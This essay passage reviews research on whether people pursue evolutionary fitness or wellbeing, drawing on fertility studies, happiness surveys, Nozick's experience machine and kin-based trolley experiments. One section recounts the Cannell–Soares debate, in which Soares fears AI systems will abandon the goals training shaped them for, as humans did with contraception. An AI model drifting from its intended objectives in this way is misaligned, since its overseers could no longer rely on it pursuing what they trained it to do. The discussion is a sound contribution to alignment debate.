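Sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable circumstances to spread their genes. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called the human birth record the central theoretical problem for their field. He found that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success or measured ability tended to have fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining noted that sociobiologists cited these generations most often.

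Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, examined whether status still helps men find mates, the step before having children. In a representative sample of French Canadian men, he too found no correlation between status and number of children, even with a more reliable measure of male fertility than usual. But status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in mating success, according to *Commentators Wanted on Reproductive Success*, a notice inviting scholars to respond to his article. Researchers had found a similar effect in many traditional societies.

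Before reliable contraception, success in mating would usually have led to children, so Pérusse's finding looks like a mismatch. It supports an evolutionary explanation of why men want status, but not the claim that men want descendants, since the men who did better at mating had no more children than the rest.

Vining's pattern is also less general than he thought. Fieder (2022) points to several studies in which men with higher incomes have more children, as do women in younger generations, and argues that it is too hasty to conclude that status-seeking is maladaptive. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that in Japan, the more men born in the early 1970s earned, the more likely they were to have children, and to have three or more. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers who took the army's ability tests. Those in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children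 than men of average ability, and those in the highest had 0.14 more. The older pattern persists elsewhere. For example, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher social position in Chile still have fewer children.

Fieder is probably right that status still helps some men reproduce. But a man who uses a good salary to have two children instead of none has a family of ordinary size, even though he could afford many more children.

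### Whether small families pay off in later generations

People with small families may have more descendants in the long run, because two prosperous children might give their parents more great-grandchildren than six poor ones. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of a similar trade-off in Finnish parish registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care.

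Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether this idea also holds in a modern society and compared it with an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to have fewer children for the sake of both, because these advantages used to help children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy nearly all children survive anyway, while the amount parents can invest in a child's skills is potentially unlimited, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* notes. Parents then keep investing in advantages that no longer bring them more descendants.

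The team started with 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. After excluding emigrants and people they could not trace, they had 13,672 cohort members. They used Swedish registers to find these members' biological descendants born up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children the cohort members' parents had, and the parents' social position.

Growing up in a small family brought social advantages. People from families of seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, roughly the difference between a pupil at the 37th percentile and an average one. They also had lower incomes and were much less likely to go to university. These comparisons allow for the parents' social position. Small families helped most when the parents were well off, perhaps because the state paid for basic schooling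 and richer parents could concentrate extra tuition on fewer children. The advantages lasted into the grandchildren's generation but faded. Family size explained an extra 2% of the variation in education among the cohort members and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

The advantages did not lead to more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and the grandchildren, if anything, had fewer children. Goodman and colleagues also found that the more children cohort members had (the average was 1.7), the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had. The relationship was nearly a straight line, even among the largest families. If having fewer children led to more descendants in later generations, people with a middling number of children should have had the most.

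They then combined the generations into one estimate of fitness. For each living descendant, they predicted the number of future children at 2009 rates and multiplied it by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A grandchild expected to have one more child added 0.25 to the total. The number of children a cohort member had correlated with this total at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

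Because family size wasn't randomly assigned, people with many children may have been healthier, or may have passed on a liking for large families, so the linear relationship between children and later descendants doesn't prove that any particular couple would have gained descendants by having another child. Wealth might also help a family line survive a famine or an invasion, but twentieth-century Sweden offered little chance to test this. The cohort also comes from one part of one country with an unusually strong welfare state. Still, if small families maximise fitness, the advantage of large ones must reverse at some point, and Goodman and colleagues saw no sign of that. Parents who limited their families ended up with fewer descendants, who were better educated and richer.

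### Whether a population of billions shows success

Low birth rates are recent, and humans have been an extraordinarily successful species by other measures. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human motives have therefore served fitness very well. He was responding to the AI researcher Nate Soares, who had used condoms as an example of human minds abandoning the purpose selection shaped them for. Soares feared that AI systems would do something similar.

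Cannell measures fitness by counting copies of human genes, and reckons that humans score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. Because he is scoring the species, he doesn't count it as failure that people eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it, or that many individuals leave no children. Failure, he says, would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and nobody has found signs of one, such as ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. He adds that some people do aim at something close to fitness, such as the old nobles who cared so much about bloodlines, and that the genes of such people would spread if other motives too often failed to produce children.

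The missing ruins are weak evidence, because if hardly any species ever became that intelligent, there would be no ruins regardless of what usually happens to those that do. A species' abundance is also a poor guide to its motives. One commenter under Cannell's post suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and observed that only cattle exceed humans, because humans breed them for food. Cattle's success by this measure is little reason to think their desires are unusually well designed.

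Cannell has a point about some motives. The human population grew so quickly in the last two centuries largely because death rates fell before birth rates did. Parents' wish to keep their children alive helped lower death rates, and in doing so it served its evolutionary function.

### Healthier children without DNA

In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer arguments like Cannell's. They accept that many people want children but deny that this amounts to wanting to spread genes. People compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants did not even try to have thousands of children. And whenever technology has let people have more of what they like without reproducing, as contraception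 does with sex, they have used it.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate having children from passing on genes by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for longer, without side effects or a change in personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have the treatment, and that almost everyone would eventually use it once it was cheap and reliable. The parents would still have the children they love, but would no longer pass on their DNA.

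This prediction is about an imaginary technology, though it is easy to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't say whether the new machinery would carry the same hereditary information in another chemical form. If it did, someone who thinks of genes as information could say that the genes had survived. The example is strongest if that information disappears and the parents don't mind.

Even then, these parents would be choosing for a child they already have. A couple who would accept the treatment for their daughter might still have wanted her to be genetically theirs when they decided to have a child. Some couples go through difficult fertility treatment to have a genetically related child, while others spend a lot of money to adopt. Parental love can plainly survive without a genetic connection, but some people may still care about that connection beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares allow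 that a few people may care deeply about their genes, but suspect that some of them mostly enjoy beating the competition and would compete just as hard over children without DNA.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, asks whether people still pursue the goals they evolved with, and separately whether pursuing those goals still leads to fitness. This debate tends to conflate the two questions. Dynomight takes a list of seven such goals from psychologists and scores each from 0 to 10, where 10 means people pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did. Status gets 10, physical needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average across all seven is 8.2. Dynomight admits to making up the numbers, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

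Almost none of these goals would lead anyone to donate sperm, yet donating can produce far more children than ordinary family life. Dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Only a few men could do this, because demand for sperm is limited, but if fitness were a common aim, men would compete fiercely to donate. On the other hand, people haven't stopped having babies altogether, even though contraception would let them. They still plan for children, freeze eggs and sometimes select embryos. Dynomight attributes much of this to culture, since many people's parents teach them to value having a family.

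Dynomight's distinction helps explain why Cannell and his opponents can look at the same people and disagree. Most evolved motives are still strong, as Cannell says, and some still lead to children. But people follow these motives even when they no longer lead to children, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

### Counting genes, descendants or species

The verdict also depends on whether one counts total numbers or relative frequency. Several of Cannell's critics object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours, but each copy slightly lowers the number of children everybody has. Carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads through the whole species, even if the species dies out as a result. A gene with the opposite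 effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

Cannell replies that a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and ended up in all ten, would obviously be a failure. He adds that selection among larger groups protects species against such genes. His critics answer that selection within species is much stronger. They seem right about what selection mostly favours, but Cannell can still care whether the species survives, which is a separate question from whether individuals spread their genes as well as they could.

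The argument is older than the debate about AI. Vining titled his 1987 response to his commentators *Relative fitness is enough*. By a relative measure, a couple who had two children for exactly the same reasons could succeed in one country and fail in another. Their genes' share of the next generation would fall by a third where the average is three children and rise by a third where it is 1.5.

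The comparison also depends on when descendants are counted. In the Swedish study, people born to parents in the better non-manual jobs had more children and grandchildren than people born to unskilled workers, but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. Poorer families had started having children earlier, at an average age of 25.8 in the cohort's generation against 27.2, so more of their great-grandchildren had been born by then. Goodman and colleagues point out that starting earlier may bring no lasting advantage, because in a shrinking population a family with short generations may die out sooner.

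The same difficulty affects Cannell's score for the whole species. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the human population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. We can't tell from either date how far the population will fall afterwards, or whether groups that still have large families will reverse the decline.

### What a family's size cannot reveal

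Even perfect birth records would show only what people chose from the options they had. A woman with seven children may have wanted them all, or she may have had no contraception, a husband who insisted, or a farm that needed workers. Another woman may have had no children because she never met anyone to have them with, even though she wanted three. Ng and Russell described the same difficulty for machines that infer goals from behaviour.

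Having many children therefore doesn't show that someone was aiming at fitness. The Dutch donor might have wanted to help childless couples, or enjoyed feeling important, or wanted to set a record. To find out, one would need to offer him something that served only one of these aims, such as a way to help the same couples have children with somebody else's sperm.

Contraception and sperm banks are useful evidence because they separate fitness from other aims without an experiment. They are strong evidence against the idea that most people are trying to spread their genes, but much weaker evidence that people pursue wellbeing. A couple who stop at two children may want more sleep, more money for each child, or time for careers that will make them both unhappy. In Sweden, smaller families were associated with better marks and higher incomes, but neither is a measure of happiness. Birth records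 cannot show whether the parents would have given up some of their own contentment for those outcomes.

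## What surveys and hypothetical choices show people want

To find out what people want, researchers have asked them to choose between imaginary lives and to predict how happy each would make them. Subjective wellbeing may be all people want if they always choose the life they expect to be happiest, but if they often choose a less happy one, they must want something else as well.

### Choosing against predicted happiness

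In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave each of 2,699 people in the United States some of 13 hypothetical choices. They asked which option would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that leave time for only six. The participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University.

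The economists asked about predicted happiness because people can act only on what they expect. Someone who takes the better-paid job and ends up miserable may have been trying to be happy and guessed wrong. But if they expected the job to make them less happy and took it anyway, they wanted something besides happiness.

People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time on average. Two unrelated answers would match only about half the time, so expected happiness clearly matters a lot. But many of the mismatches ran in one direction. In Denver, 12% of people thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would choose the higher-paying job, and only 1% did the opposite. In the telephone survey the figures were 7% and 1%, and among the students 23% and 1%. If people had just been careless, more of the mismatches would have run the other way.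 As a check, the economists also offered the students an apple or an orange, where little is at stake except enjoyment. Choices and predictions differed in only 5% of the answers, in no consistent direction.

The gap was widest for the choice between following a passion and taking a more practical career, one of several dilemmas the team based on what students listed as the biggest decisions they had made. Of the students who expected one path to make them happier than the other, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, while 3% did the reverse. In a choice between colleges, 22% expected to be happier at a sociable college but would go to a highly selective one, and 3% did the reverse. The theory that people pursue their own happiness therefore predicts choices between fruits well but choices between careers rather badly. Choices like the one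 between an apple and an orange are much more common, but career choices seem a better guide to what people want from their lives.

In all seven dilemmas where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more than their predictions of happiness would suggest. A small trial at the end of the research found the same pattern with things other than money. It asked people whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Most people chose 1990 and thought they would be happier born then. Among those whose two answers differed, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than the reverse. More people also chose the world with women's freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than the reverse.

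The economists also had the students rate how each option would affect 11 other parts of life, including health, romance, social status and sense of purpose. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices within each dilemma, the other 11 ratings together for 21%, and all 12 for 41%. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale for choice. The rise was 0.12 points for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

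These figures may overstate the importance of happiness. People usually expect a job that gives them a purpose to make them happier too, so their happiness ratings already reflect some of what they value for other reasons. Benjamin and colleagues also think that any important factors they didn't measure probably inflated the figure for happiness. In the choice between passion and career, happiness alone explained only 24% of the variation, and the other 11 considerations added another 13 percentage points.

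The 83% also depends on how much happiness the dilemmas asked people to give up. Some of the Denver patients chose three times between an easier life with a good income and a harder one that would leave a lasting legacy, with a different income each time. About 12% chose against their predicted happiness at any one income, but 22% of those who responded consistently to the rising income did so at least once. A man who thinks the legacy would make him happier may choose it over a modest income but give it up for a large one. If he were asked only once, he could easily appear to care only about happiness.

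When the economists asked the students about any choices they had made against their own happiness, only 7% said the choices were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against long-term success. Some psychologists do regard such choices as mistakes, because they identify a person's welfare with how happy she turns out to be. But a woman who picks the practical career so she can support her parents has not miscalculated, and one can call her choice a mistake only by assuming that her own happiness is what she should want.

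The survey's design explains part of the gap. People who answer both questions may infer that the researchers expect two different answers. When each person answered only the question about choice or only the one about happiness, the average difference between the two sets of answers fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, about two-thirds of its original size.

### Family, satisfaction and the ability to have children

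In real dilemmas, goods come bundled together, so it is hard to tell which one influenced someone's choice. A better-paid job, for example, may also bring more status and less time at home. The same economists and Nichole Szembrot tried to separate these goods in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2014. They searched the writings of philosophers, psychologists and economists for everything proposed as part of a good life, added ideas of their own, and ended up with 136 items.

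More than 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of imaginary futures. The two futures in each pair differed in two to six respects over the next four years, and respondents were to assume that everything else was equal. One future might offer much better health, and the other a somewhat stronger sense of purpose. Because a computer randomly chose the items and the size of the differences, the economists could estimate a separate weight for each item. A weight of 0.46 means that moving a "much higher" level of that item from one future to the other shifts people's preference by 46% of the full scale on average.

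| What differed between the two futures | Weight in personal choices |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 |
| Your family's happiness | 0.43 |
| Your health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person who lives by your values | 0.40 |
| Satisfaction with your life | 0.31 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Your romantic relationships, love life or sex life | 0.24 |
| Your ability to have and raise children | 0.20 |
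| The amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 |
| Others remembering you long after your death | 0.04 |
| Your social status | −0.06 |
| Your power over other people | −0.09 |

Satisfaction with life ranked eleventh among the 108 items that could apply to everybody, so it matters, but so do many other things. Neither of the top two items is only about the respondent's own wellbeing. These results could fit a theory that counts other people's wellbeing as well as the respondent's own. A mother who would accept a duller life so that her son could have a happier one is still pursuing somebody's happiness. If humanity consists largely of people like her, one could say that it wants wellbeing, even though each person's aims extend beyond their own.

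Morality and freedom fit that theory less well. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people to vote on imaginary national policies, the largest weight, 0.39, went to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power. Having many options and the freedom to choose among them got 0.35, while people's satisfaction with their lives got 0.18. The instructions told voters to hold happiness and satisfaction constant unless the survey listed a difference, so those who followed them gave freedom some weight beyond any happiness they expected it to bring.

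The ability to have and raise children came seventieth, level with pleasure. This is weaker evidence against fitness than it seems, because about 43% of the respondents were 50 or older and the futures lasted only four years. A retired man with three grown children may be glad he had them but have little use for the ability to have more. A woman undergoing fertility treatment might rank that ability first, but the economists averaged the answers of people in such different situations.

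The high weights on family are also weaker evidence that people want evolutionary fitness than they seem. They concern how well a person's family is doing, which can improve without the family getting bigger. A couple might give up a great deal for their two children's happiness and still dread having six.

### Caring for family and finding a partner

Some psychologists start from the problems that human ancestors had to solve rather than from philosophers' lists. Kenrick and Krems (2018), in *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives*, describe separate motives for meeting bodily needs, protecting oneself, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children. They argue that each motive evolved under its own pressures and follows its own rules. For example, it makes sense to keep track of favours with an acquaintance but not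 with a baby.

Arizona State University's *Caring for family is what motivates people worldwide* (2019) reports that in a survey of over 7,000 people in 27 countries, people consistently gave the highest ratings to caring for relatives and keeping a partner. They rated finding a mate lower, although evolutionary psychologists have studied sexual attraction and the choice of partners at great length. College students, men and single people put relatively more emphasis on finding a mate, but Ko, Pick and colleagues (2019), in *Family Matters*, found that even they rated caring for relatives higher. A follow-up, *Family still matters*, covered 42 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

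The team later found coding errors in the Spanish data and published a *Corrigendum* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2021). The errors affected the scores for family care and for keeping a partner, but errors in one of 27 countries are unlikely to have produced such a general pattern.

The ranking fits Hamilton's theory of kin selection, since caring for relatives is one of the main ways people have spread their genes. It supports the view that people want the things their evolved motives are directed at, but it doesn't show that they want to spread their genes, which is why those motives evolved. The survey measured how much people cared about looking after their families, and the answer would be the same whether they loved their relatives or were calculating how many genes they shared with them.

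People who put family first also reported higher wellbeing, while those who put finding a mate first were less satisfied with life and more often anxious or depressed. In an Association for Psychological Science press release, Kenrick concluded that people might expect numerous sexual partners to make them happy but "are happiest taking care of the people they already have". That may be true, but the causation could also run the other way. A lonely man has good reason to make finding a partner his priority, and a woman with a loving husband and healthy children has reason both to put them first and to be content. The correlation doesn't show that the lonely man would be happier if he stopped looking.

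### Self-actualisation and status

The psychologist Abraham Maslow held that once people are safe, fed, loved and respected, they still want to become everything they are capable of becoming. He called this need *self-actualisation*. In his example, a musician must make music to be ultimately happy. Popular versions of his theory show self-actualisation at the top of a pyramid of human needs.

In 2017, Krems, Kenrick and Rebecca Neel gave participants a description of one kind of wellbeing, such as self-actualisation, subjective wellbeing, or a life of pleasure without pain, and asked them to write down what they would be doing if they achieved it. Some imagined publishing a book, and others imagined lunch with close friends or more time with their children. The participants then reread their answers and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly their answers reflected each evolved motive.

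People linked their descriptions of self-actualisation most strongly to status, and their descriptions of subjective wellbeing most strongly to friendship. They linked a meaningful life strongly to both friendship and care for relatives. Kenrick and Krems take this as support for removing self-actualisation from the top of the pyramid. They doubt that ancestors who had secured food, friends and respect would have evolved to go off on their own and play music for its own sake. They think creative work was more likely a way to win respect and attract mates.

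The ratings support only part of this. A novelist's ideal life may include admiring reviews even if she doesn't write to get them. To find out whether she is after status, one could offer her the reviews for a book that someone else had secretly written. Refusing would show only that she now wants to write. It would not disprove that the love of writing evolved because writing, or storytelling before it, brought respect or some other reward.

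What people expected to bring them wellbeing also varied with their circumstances. Single men associated it more with status and finding a mate than men with partners did. Parents associated it more with caring for relatives than childless people did, and younger and older adults both emphasized friends more than middle-aged adults did. Kenrick and Krems suggest that people may have several kinds of wellbeing, one for each motive. Their example is a successful young fund manager who reaches his thirties delighted with his career but unhappy about having no wife or children. If they are right, he has to combine feelings that have little in common to say how satisfied he is with his life overall, and nobody yet knows how people do that.

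Kenrick and Krems acknowledge that these are beliefs about wellbeing, which could be wrong. Perhaps status would make people feel better than their friends do. In one survey, people rated family as what matters most to them, but in the other, Americans who imagined a life high in subjective wellbeing thought mainly of friends. The questions and samples differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the economists' finding that what people consider most important is not always what they expect to feel best.

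### Whether children make people happy

Parenthood is an especially useful case because it affects both fitness and wellbeing. A wish for happiness could explain why people have children if children reliably made parents happier. But if people want children even though children make parents less happy, something else must explain that desire.

Kenrick and Krems mention that some researchers connect parenting with unhappiness and others with a sense of meaning. Both could be right, since parents' day-to-day feelings can differ from how they judge their lives. Comparisons between parents and childless people are also hard to interpret because people who have children may already differ from those who don't in health, money, or how much they wanted a family.

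The happiness gap between parents and childless adults seems to depend heavily on where they live. The sociologists Jennifer Glass, Robin Simon and Matthew Andersson compared 22 rich countries in a 2016 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Parents were less happy than childless adults in many of them, and the gap was largest in the United States. It was smaller in countries with more generous family policies, particularly paid leave and help with the cost of childcare, and childless people were no less happy in those countries. Countries with generous policies differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policies narrowed the gap. But it makes it hard to say that children in themselves make people unhappy, since parents' survey answers may reflect the cost of childcare as much as human nature.

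The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, found a similar split between satisfaction and meaning on a much larger scale. It surveys more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries about their health, relationships, character and purpose as well as their happiness. Some richer countries scored well on overall life evaluation but less well on meaning. A government trying to give people what they want would have to decide which of these to improve, and a single happiness score would hide the difference between them.

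None of this settles why people have children. A couple may have a baby because they expect it to make them happier, and be mistaken, as Wilkinson suspects many are about large families. Or they may expect years of bad sleep and want a child regardless. None of the 13 dilemmas was about having children, but the method that Benjamin and colleagues used for jobs and colleges could distinguish these couples by asking people who are considering a child whether they would have one and whether they expect to be happier if they do.

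### The experience machine

Surveys usually ask people to trade a little happiness for a little of something else. The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a much starker choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that neuroscientists had built a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You could feel yourself writing a great novel or making a friend while your body floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all really happening. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected you to refuse.

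If people cared only about how life feels from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thought they would refuse because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person and live in contact with something real. The example concerns experience in general, so it is broader than a test of happiness questionnaires. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish their own research from such thought experiments for this reason, and because the machine is so extreme.

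Philosophers have since presented versions of Nozick's experience machine thought experiment to groups of volunteers. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that a large majority refused Nozick's original offer. But some of their reasons had nothing to do with whether their experiences would be real. People worried that the machine would break down or that their families would need them, although the thought experiment is meant to exclude such problems. A woman who stays out to look after her children may not care whether her experiences are real.

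Refusal could also come from *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. If they cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, only about half did. When he told them they would wake up in a high-security prison, most preferred to stay in the machine. When he told them they would wake up as a rich artist in Monaco, about half chose to stay.

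The Monaco version is the hardest to explain by a love of reality or pleasure, since leaving promised plenty of both. Many people seem to have been attached to the life they knew, including their friends and family, even if a machine had produced it. Status quo bias therefore explains much of the refusal. But if it were the only influence, most of those who knew nothing about their real life should have stayed where they were. Some of those who left may have been curious or hoped for something better, but probably many also wanted their lives to be real.

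Weijers tried to remove the bias toward the familiar by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Opinion was then fairly evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's machine with pills. Fewer than a third of their participants would connect to the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and a large majority would take one that improved their overall functioning.

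Nozick's original example therefore makes people seem to care less about experience than they do, because much of the resistance is to tanks, electrodes and leaving home. But even in the milder versions, at least a large minority of people turn down the better experiences. This roughly matches the surveys of ordinary choices. People want their lives to feel good, and most want other things too, but they differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

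### An offer to spread one's genes

In 2022, Nate Soares proposed a counterpart to the machine, with fitness in place of pleasure. Someone offers to kill you now and replace you with a being made from your atoms that will spread your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. If you wanted fitness above all else, this would be about the best offer you could get. Soares finds it abhorrent and expects his readers to agree.

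People might refuse just because they don't want to die. Soares partly anticipates this by saying that he would gladly accept another replacement, one that used his atoms to bring about what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. This suggests that death alone doesn't put him off, but he adds that he would expect such a being to bring him back to life. His two answers are therefore hard to compare, because his death may be only temporary under the second offer, unlike the death he would accept for his genes under the first.

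He also describes an offer in which nobody dies. People enjoy beautiful scenery, and this pleasure may have led their ancestors to settle in safe places with plenty of food. Suppose someone could replace that enjoyment with a system of reasoning that found such places more reliably, and could exactly offset any loss of charm to potential partners. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept the operation, but most people would presumably want to keep enjoying the scenery.

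Soares mentions the reply that no small change to a person's mind is likely to raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have found it already. The offers therefore have to be strange, and people's reactions to strange offers are unreliable, as the experience machine shows. Soares also relies on his own reaction and the reactions he expects from readers, while De Brigard and the others collected answers from volunteers. A fair comparison would need versions of the offer that correct for status quo bias in the same way.

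In one hypothetical case, a man learns that a fertility clinic has been using his sperm for 20 years without telling him, and that he has 300 healthy children whom he will never meet. The clinic asks whether it should continue. He would not have to die or do anything unfamiliar, and the status quo favours his genes. If fitness were his main aim, he should be thrilled by the news and want the clinic to continue. Some men might be pleased, but others might well be furious, or wonder mainly whether the children were happy.

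Soares's offer requires less imagination than the experience machine, because sperm donation is already a similar choice in the real world. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, while people readily pay for films, games and drugs that provide a few hours of pleasant illusion. Neither comparison is exact, since donating is a nuisance and a film ends. But when philosophers make the experience machine less disruptive, about half of the people they ask are tempted by it. A less disruptive version of Soares's offer would probably not tempt nearly as many.

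### What people leave out of their answers

All of these results depend on what people tell researchers, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In the study of 136 items, satisfaction with life had a weight of 0.31, but the Cantril ladder, another standard measure of how people judge their lives, had a weight of only 0.09. Benjamin and colleagues had expected the ladder to do well, and they suggest that some people may have understood a higher rung as a higher rank. In the 2012 study, considerations near the top of a list seemed to influence choices more than those lower down, and happiness had less weight as one of 12 items than when the economists asked about it separately.

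People also want to look good, to themselves as well as to others. In the 2012 study, students were more likely to choose options that they expected to raise their social status, even after the economists allowed for predicted happiness. The effect was particularly clear when they chose between a passion and a career. But when the later survey openly listed status as something to gain, its weight was slightly negative, as if people wanted less of it. The samples were different, so the contrast isn't conclusive, but Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they wished they had, or "laundered" their real ones.

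Whether laundering is a fault depends on what the survey is for. Someone trying to predict which job a student will take needs to know how much the student cares about status, whether or not she is proud of it. Someone who wants to know what she would endorse on reflection may prefer the laundered answer. The economists asked some people both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed 28% of the time.

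People also don't have to pay for their hypothetical choices. A student who says she would fly home for Thanksgiving instead of saving the fare doesn't have to buy a ticket. Her real choice shows whether she would pay, but it can also mislead, since she might stay at college because a friend pressured her or because she put off booking until the flights were full. Her hypothetical answer can therefore sometimes be a better guide to what she wants than her actual choice.

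Asking people what they want is least useful when they don't know their own motives. If Kenrick and Krems are right that painters paint partly to win respect and attract mates, many painters would sincerely deny it. A survey therefore can't rule out a hidden wish for descendants. But a hidden motive should still affect what people do. A painter who unknowingly wants status will probably care which gallery shows her work. A hidden wish to have as many descendants as possible should likewise show up in birth records, and for the most part it doesn't.

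## Experiments on whether moral intuitions notice fitness

Many of people's views about what others may do are *moral intuitions*, judgements of right or wrong that come to mind without conscious reasoning. If people valued fitness without realising it, these judgements might reflect that even though their plans for their own lives don't.

The claim that moral intuitions are blind to fitness can mean three things. It can mean that they contain no concept of fitness, so nobody condemns an act because it will leave fewer copies of certain genes. It can also mean that they don't respond to factors that affect fitness, such as kinship, or that people condemn acts that would raise fitness. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, a smoke alarm has no concept of fire but responds to smoke, including smoke from burnt toast.

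Evidence that people condemn acts that raise fitness is easy to misread when the acts raise someone else's fitness. Most people are appalled by a fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm, although he may have dozens of children as a result. But their disapproval doesn't reduce the number of descendants they have themselves, and it may even protect them from men like him. A fair test needs an act that would raise the fitness of the person judging it.

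### Sparing relatives, toddlers and partners

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by flipping a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say they would flip the switch. In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (2010), Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues varied who was on the side track. They wrote 32 versions, in which the one person might be, for example, a 2-year-old niece, a 20-year-old male cousin or a 70-year-old stranger. Each of the 652 people they approached at a farmers' market got only one version, so nobody could adjust an answer about a cousin to fit an earlier answer about a stranger.

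When the one person was a stranger, 77% would flip the switch. This fell to 52% for cousins, great-aunts and great-uncles, 47% for closer relatives such as grandparents and half-siblings, and 34% for parents, children and full siblings. Only 34% would sacrifice a 2-year-old, compared with 56% to 62% for people aged 20, 45 or 70.

Moral judgements therefore do respond to things that affect fitness, but not in the way that maximizing fitness would require. Under Hamilton's rule, the five strangers have no weight because their relatedness is zero, so anybody who cared only about fitness would refuse to kill even a cousin to save them. Yet about half of the participants would kill the cousin, and a third would kill their own child, parent or sibling. The effect of age doesn't match fitness either. A 20-year-old will probably have children and a 70-year-old almost certainly won't, but participants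 were about as willing to sacrifice one as the other. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues also did not find that kinship mattered less when the relative was old. Participants seem to have been protecting toddlers and family members regardless of how much those people could still do to pass on their genes.

A second experiment, with 956 students, put a romantic partner on the side track. Of the students in a relationship, 25% would sacrifice their partner to save five others, compared with 50% of single students, who had to imagine a partner. In both groups, between 73% and 80% would sacrifice anyone else, and whether that person was of the opposite sex made no clear difference. So students protected the person they loved but not potential mates in general. *Sacrificing men to save women* (Shemanski, 2015) describes a study that points the other way. Men in that study were more willing to save one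 person at the expense of several if that person had more reproductive value to them, such as a possible partner rather than a sexual rival.

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues conclude that people's hypothetical decisions follow the laws of inclusive fitness. Love would explain their results at least as well, since people are usually closer to a brother than to a great-uncle. The team planned further research to see whether the effect of kinship shrinks once emotional closeness is taken into account. If it does, the decisions depend on love, and on fitness only as far as love happens to follow it.

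### Growing up with a brother or sister

Sibling incest lets researchers separate the cue people respond to from the fitness effect behind it. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should have favoured people who avoided sex with their siblings. People cannot see relatedness, but in 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together become sexually uninterested in each other. This would usually prevent sibling incest, because children who grow up together are usually siblings.

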